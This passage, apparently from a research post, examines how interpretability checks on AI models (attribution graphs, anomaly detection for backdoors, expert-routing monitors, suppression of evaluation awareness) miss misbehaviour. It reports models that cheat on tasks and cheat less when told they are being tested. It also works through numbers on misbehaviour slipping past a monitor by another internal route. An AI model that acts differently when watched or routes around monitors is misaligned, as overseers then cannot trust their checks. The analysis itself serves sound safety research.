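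Anthropic researchers introduced these graphs in 2025 and reported that the graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they had tried. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic sometimes used gradient attribution, a simpler related method, to identify features that affect an output. Anthropic had difficulty explaining how training had changed the model's misconduct in terms of particular internal representations. Searching the training data for key phrases was sometimes more successful.

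### Flagging unusual routes

In mechanistic anomaly detection, researchers measure the internal activity behind outputs they trust, then flag new outputs that the model produces in a different way, so they don't need to identify the harmful mechanism.

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, measure how well trusted examples explain a model's output, and flag the output if the explanation is poor. They tested the method on backdoors, which are hidden triggers that someone plants during training. On image models, across seven attacks and four datasets, it had an average effectiveness rating of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. It also improved detection of several kinds of backdoor in language models. But backdoors are a favourable test, because the attacker has added a mechanism that ordinary inputs don't need.

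Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) got less consistent results in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They tried many combinations of internal features and scoring rules. Some worked well on particular tasks, but none worked on every model and task. They think the approach could be useful when stakes are low, but is not yet ready for high-stakes use.

This kind of check assumes that harmful outputs have unusual causes and harmless ones don't. A harmless output can have unusual causes when the task is unfamiliar. Lies won't stand out as unusual if the model produces them with the same mechanisms it uses to write fiction, or if the trusted examples already contain undetected lies.

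In mixture-of-experts models, recording which experts the router picks takes little extra computation, since the model already makes these choices as it runs. Wang and colleagues suggested monitoring them in EMO, but did not test the idea as a safety check. A router that picks eight of 128 experts has about 1.4 trillion possible combinations in each layer, so a detector can't just flag combinations it hasn't seen before and has to use coarser patterns, such as how often each expert runs. These patterns may be of little use for detecting deception, given that only the Arabic experts in Command A+ clearly qualified as a module.

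### What a check misses when it sees one route

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1,000 conversations. In 90% of them the behaviour runs through route A and in 10% through route B. A check watches only A and catches 95% of the cases that use it. The table compares this model with two possible successors that misbehave just as often (all numbers are invented):

| | Original: 90% A | Successor 1: 60% A | Successor 2: 10% A |
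|---|---|---|---|
| Caught | 855 | 570 | 95 |
| Missed on route A | 45 | 30 | 5 |
| Missed on route B | 100 | 400 | 900 |
| Total missed | 145 | 430 | 905 |

In the first successor, misses nearly triple while alarms fall by a third, so the developer might think the behaviour has become rarer. More examples of route A could eliminate the misses in the second row, but not those in the third.

Watching more conversations helps only if the route varies between them. If the original model misbehaves three times and uses a route chosen independently each time, the check has a 0.3% chance of missing all three (0.145³). But if the model always uses route B in long coding sessions, the check will miss all misbehavior in those sessions.

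Another difficulty is that suppressing a component can change which components the model uses. If B takes over whenever A is suppressed (a form of self-repair), suppressing A may not change the output, even if A normally handles every case.

The causes of a model's behaviour can change quickly between versions. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested two Claude models on a task that tempts them to cheat, with and without a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark. The line lowered the cheating rate from 57% to 53% in Fable 5.1, and from 34% to 7% in Fable 5.2, which came out about ten weeks later. The result is tentative and covers one environment, but a developer who had found that test awareness hardly mattered in 5.1 would have been wrong to assume the same of 5.2.

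### What developers have to redo for each model

| Check | What they must find again | How they could test completeness | What more data would not fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named features | Features, their meanings and thresholds | Plant a behaviour and count how often the listed features fire | Concepts nobody thought to list |
| Suppression | Vectors and a safe strength | Confirm with a separate detector that awareness is gone, then look for backups | Side effects on related abilities, such as recognizing misuse |
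| Attribution graphs | Sparse features and every graph | Ablate the graph's features in the intact model and see whether the behaviour survives | Other circuits that can produce the same output |
| Unusual routes | The normal range for trusted outputs | Plant behaviours that share mechanisms with ordinary tasks | Harm that uses a normal route |
| Expert routing | Each expert's usual role | Mask the watched experts and see whether the behaviour survives | Different computations in the same experts |

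The method for building a check can carry over to other models even though the specific components it relies on don't. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) applies one method to six open-weight models, but has to compute the awareness direction separately for each model and layer. Anthropic found that even within one model, the effects of individual features often changed during the later stages of training. A feature identified in an early snapshot may therefore have a different role in the released model.

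None of this establishes that coverage gets steadily worse with size. But Longterm Wiki cites a finding that evaluation awareness increases with size across 15 open-weight models of up to 70 billion parameters, which would make the suppression problem harder. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes and that models' tendencies may change suddenly with scale.

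Planted behaviours provide the clearest test of completeness because researchers know what they planted. In Anthropic's *Auditing hidden objectives*, researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and had four teams investigate it without knowing what the objective was. Three teams found it, using a mix of SAE features, behavioural tests and training data. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes models trained to act differently during evaluations, which researchers can use to test suppression. However, a planted behaviour may use a simpler mechanism than one that develops in ordinary training.

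### The case for partial checks

Defenders of these checks don't need them to be complete. Nguyen and colleagues present internal analysis as support for behavioural tests, and Anthropic uses it that way. Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems that feature monitoring of Mythos Preview had found, but it never used the feature activations as a direct training signal, which avoided directly rewarding the model for suppressing them.

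How much a partial check adds depends on whether it misses the same cases as the behavioural tests. Suppose the tests miss 10% of the cases on route A and 80% of those on route B. In the original model, they miss 170 of the 1,000 cases, and adding the internal check halves that to about 85. If the two methods' errors were independent, only about 25 cases would get past both. A different set of tests that misses 20% of the cases on each route would miss more on its own (200), but only 29 would get past both those tests and the internal check. A developer who already watches route A should therefore choose behavioural tests based on how well they catch cases that don't use that route.
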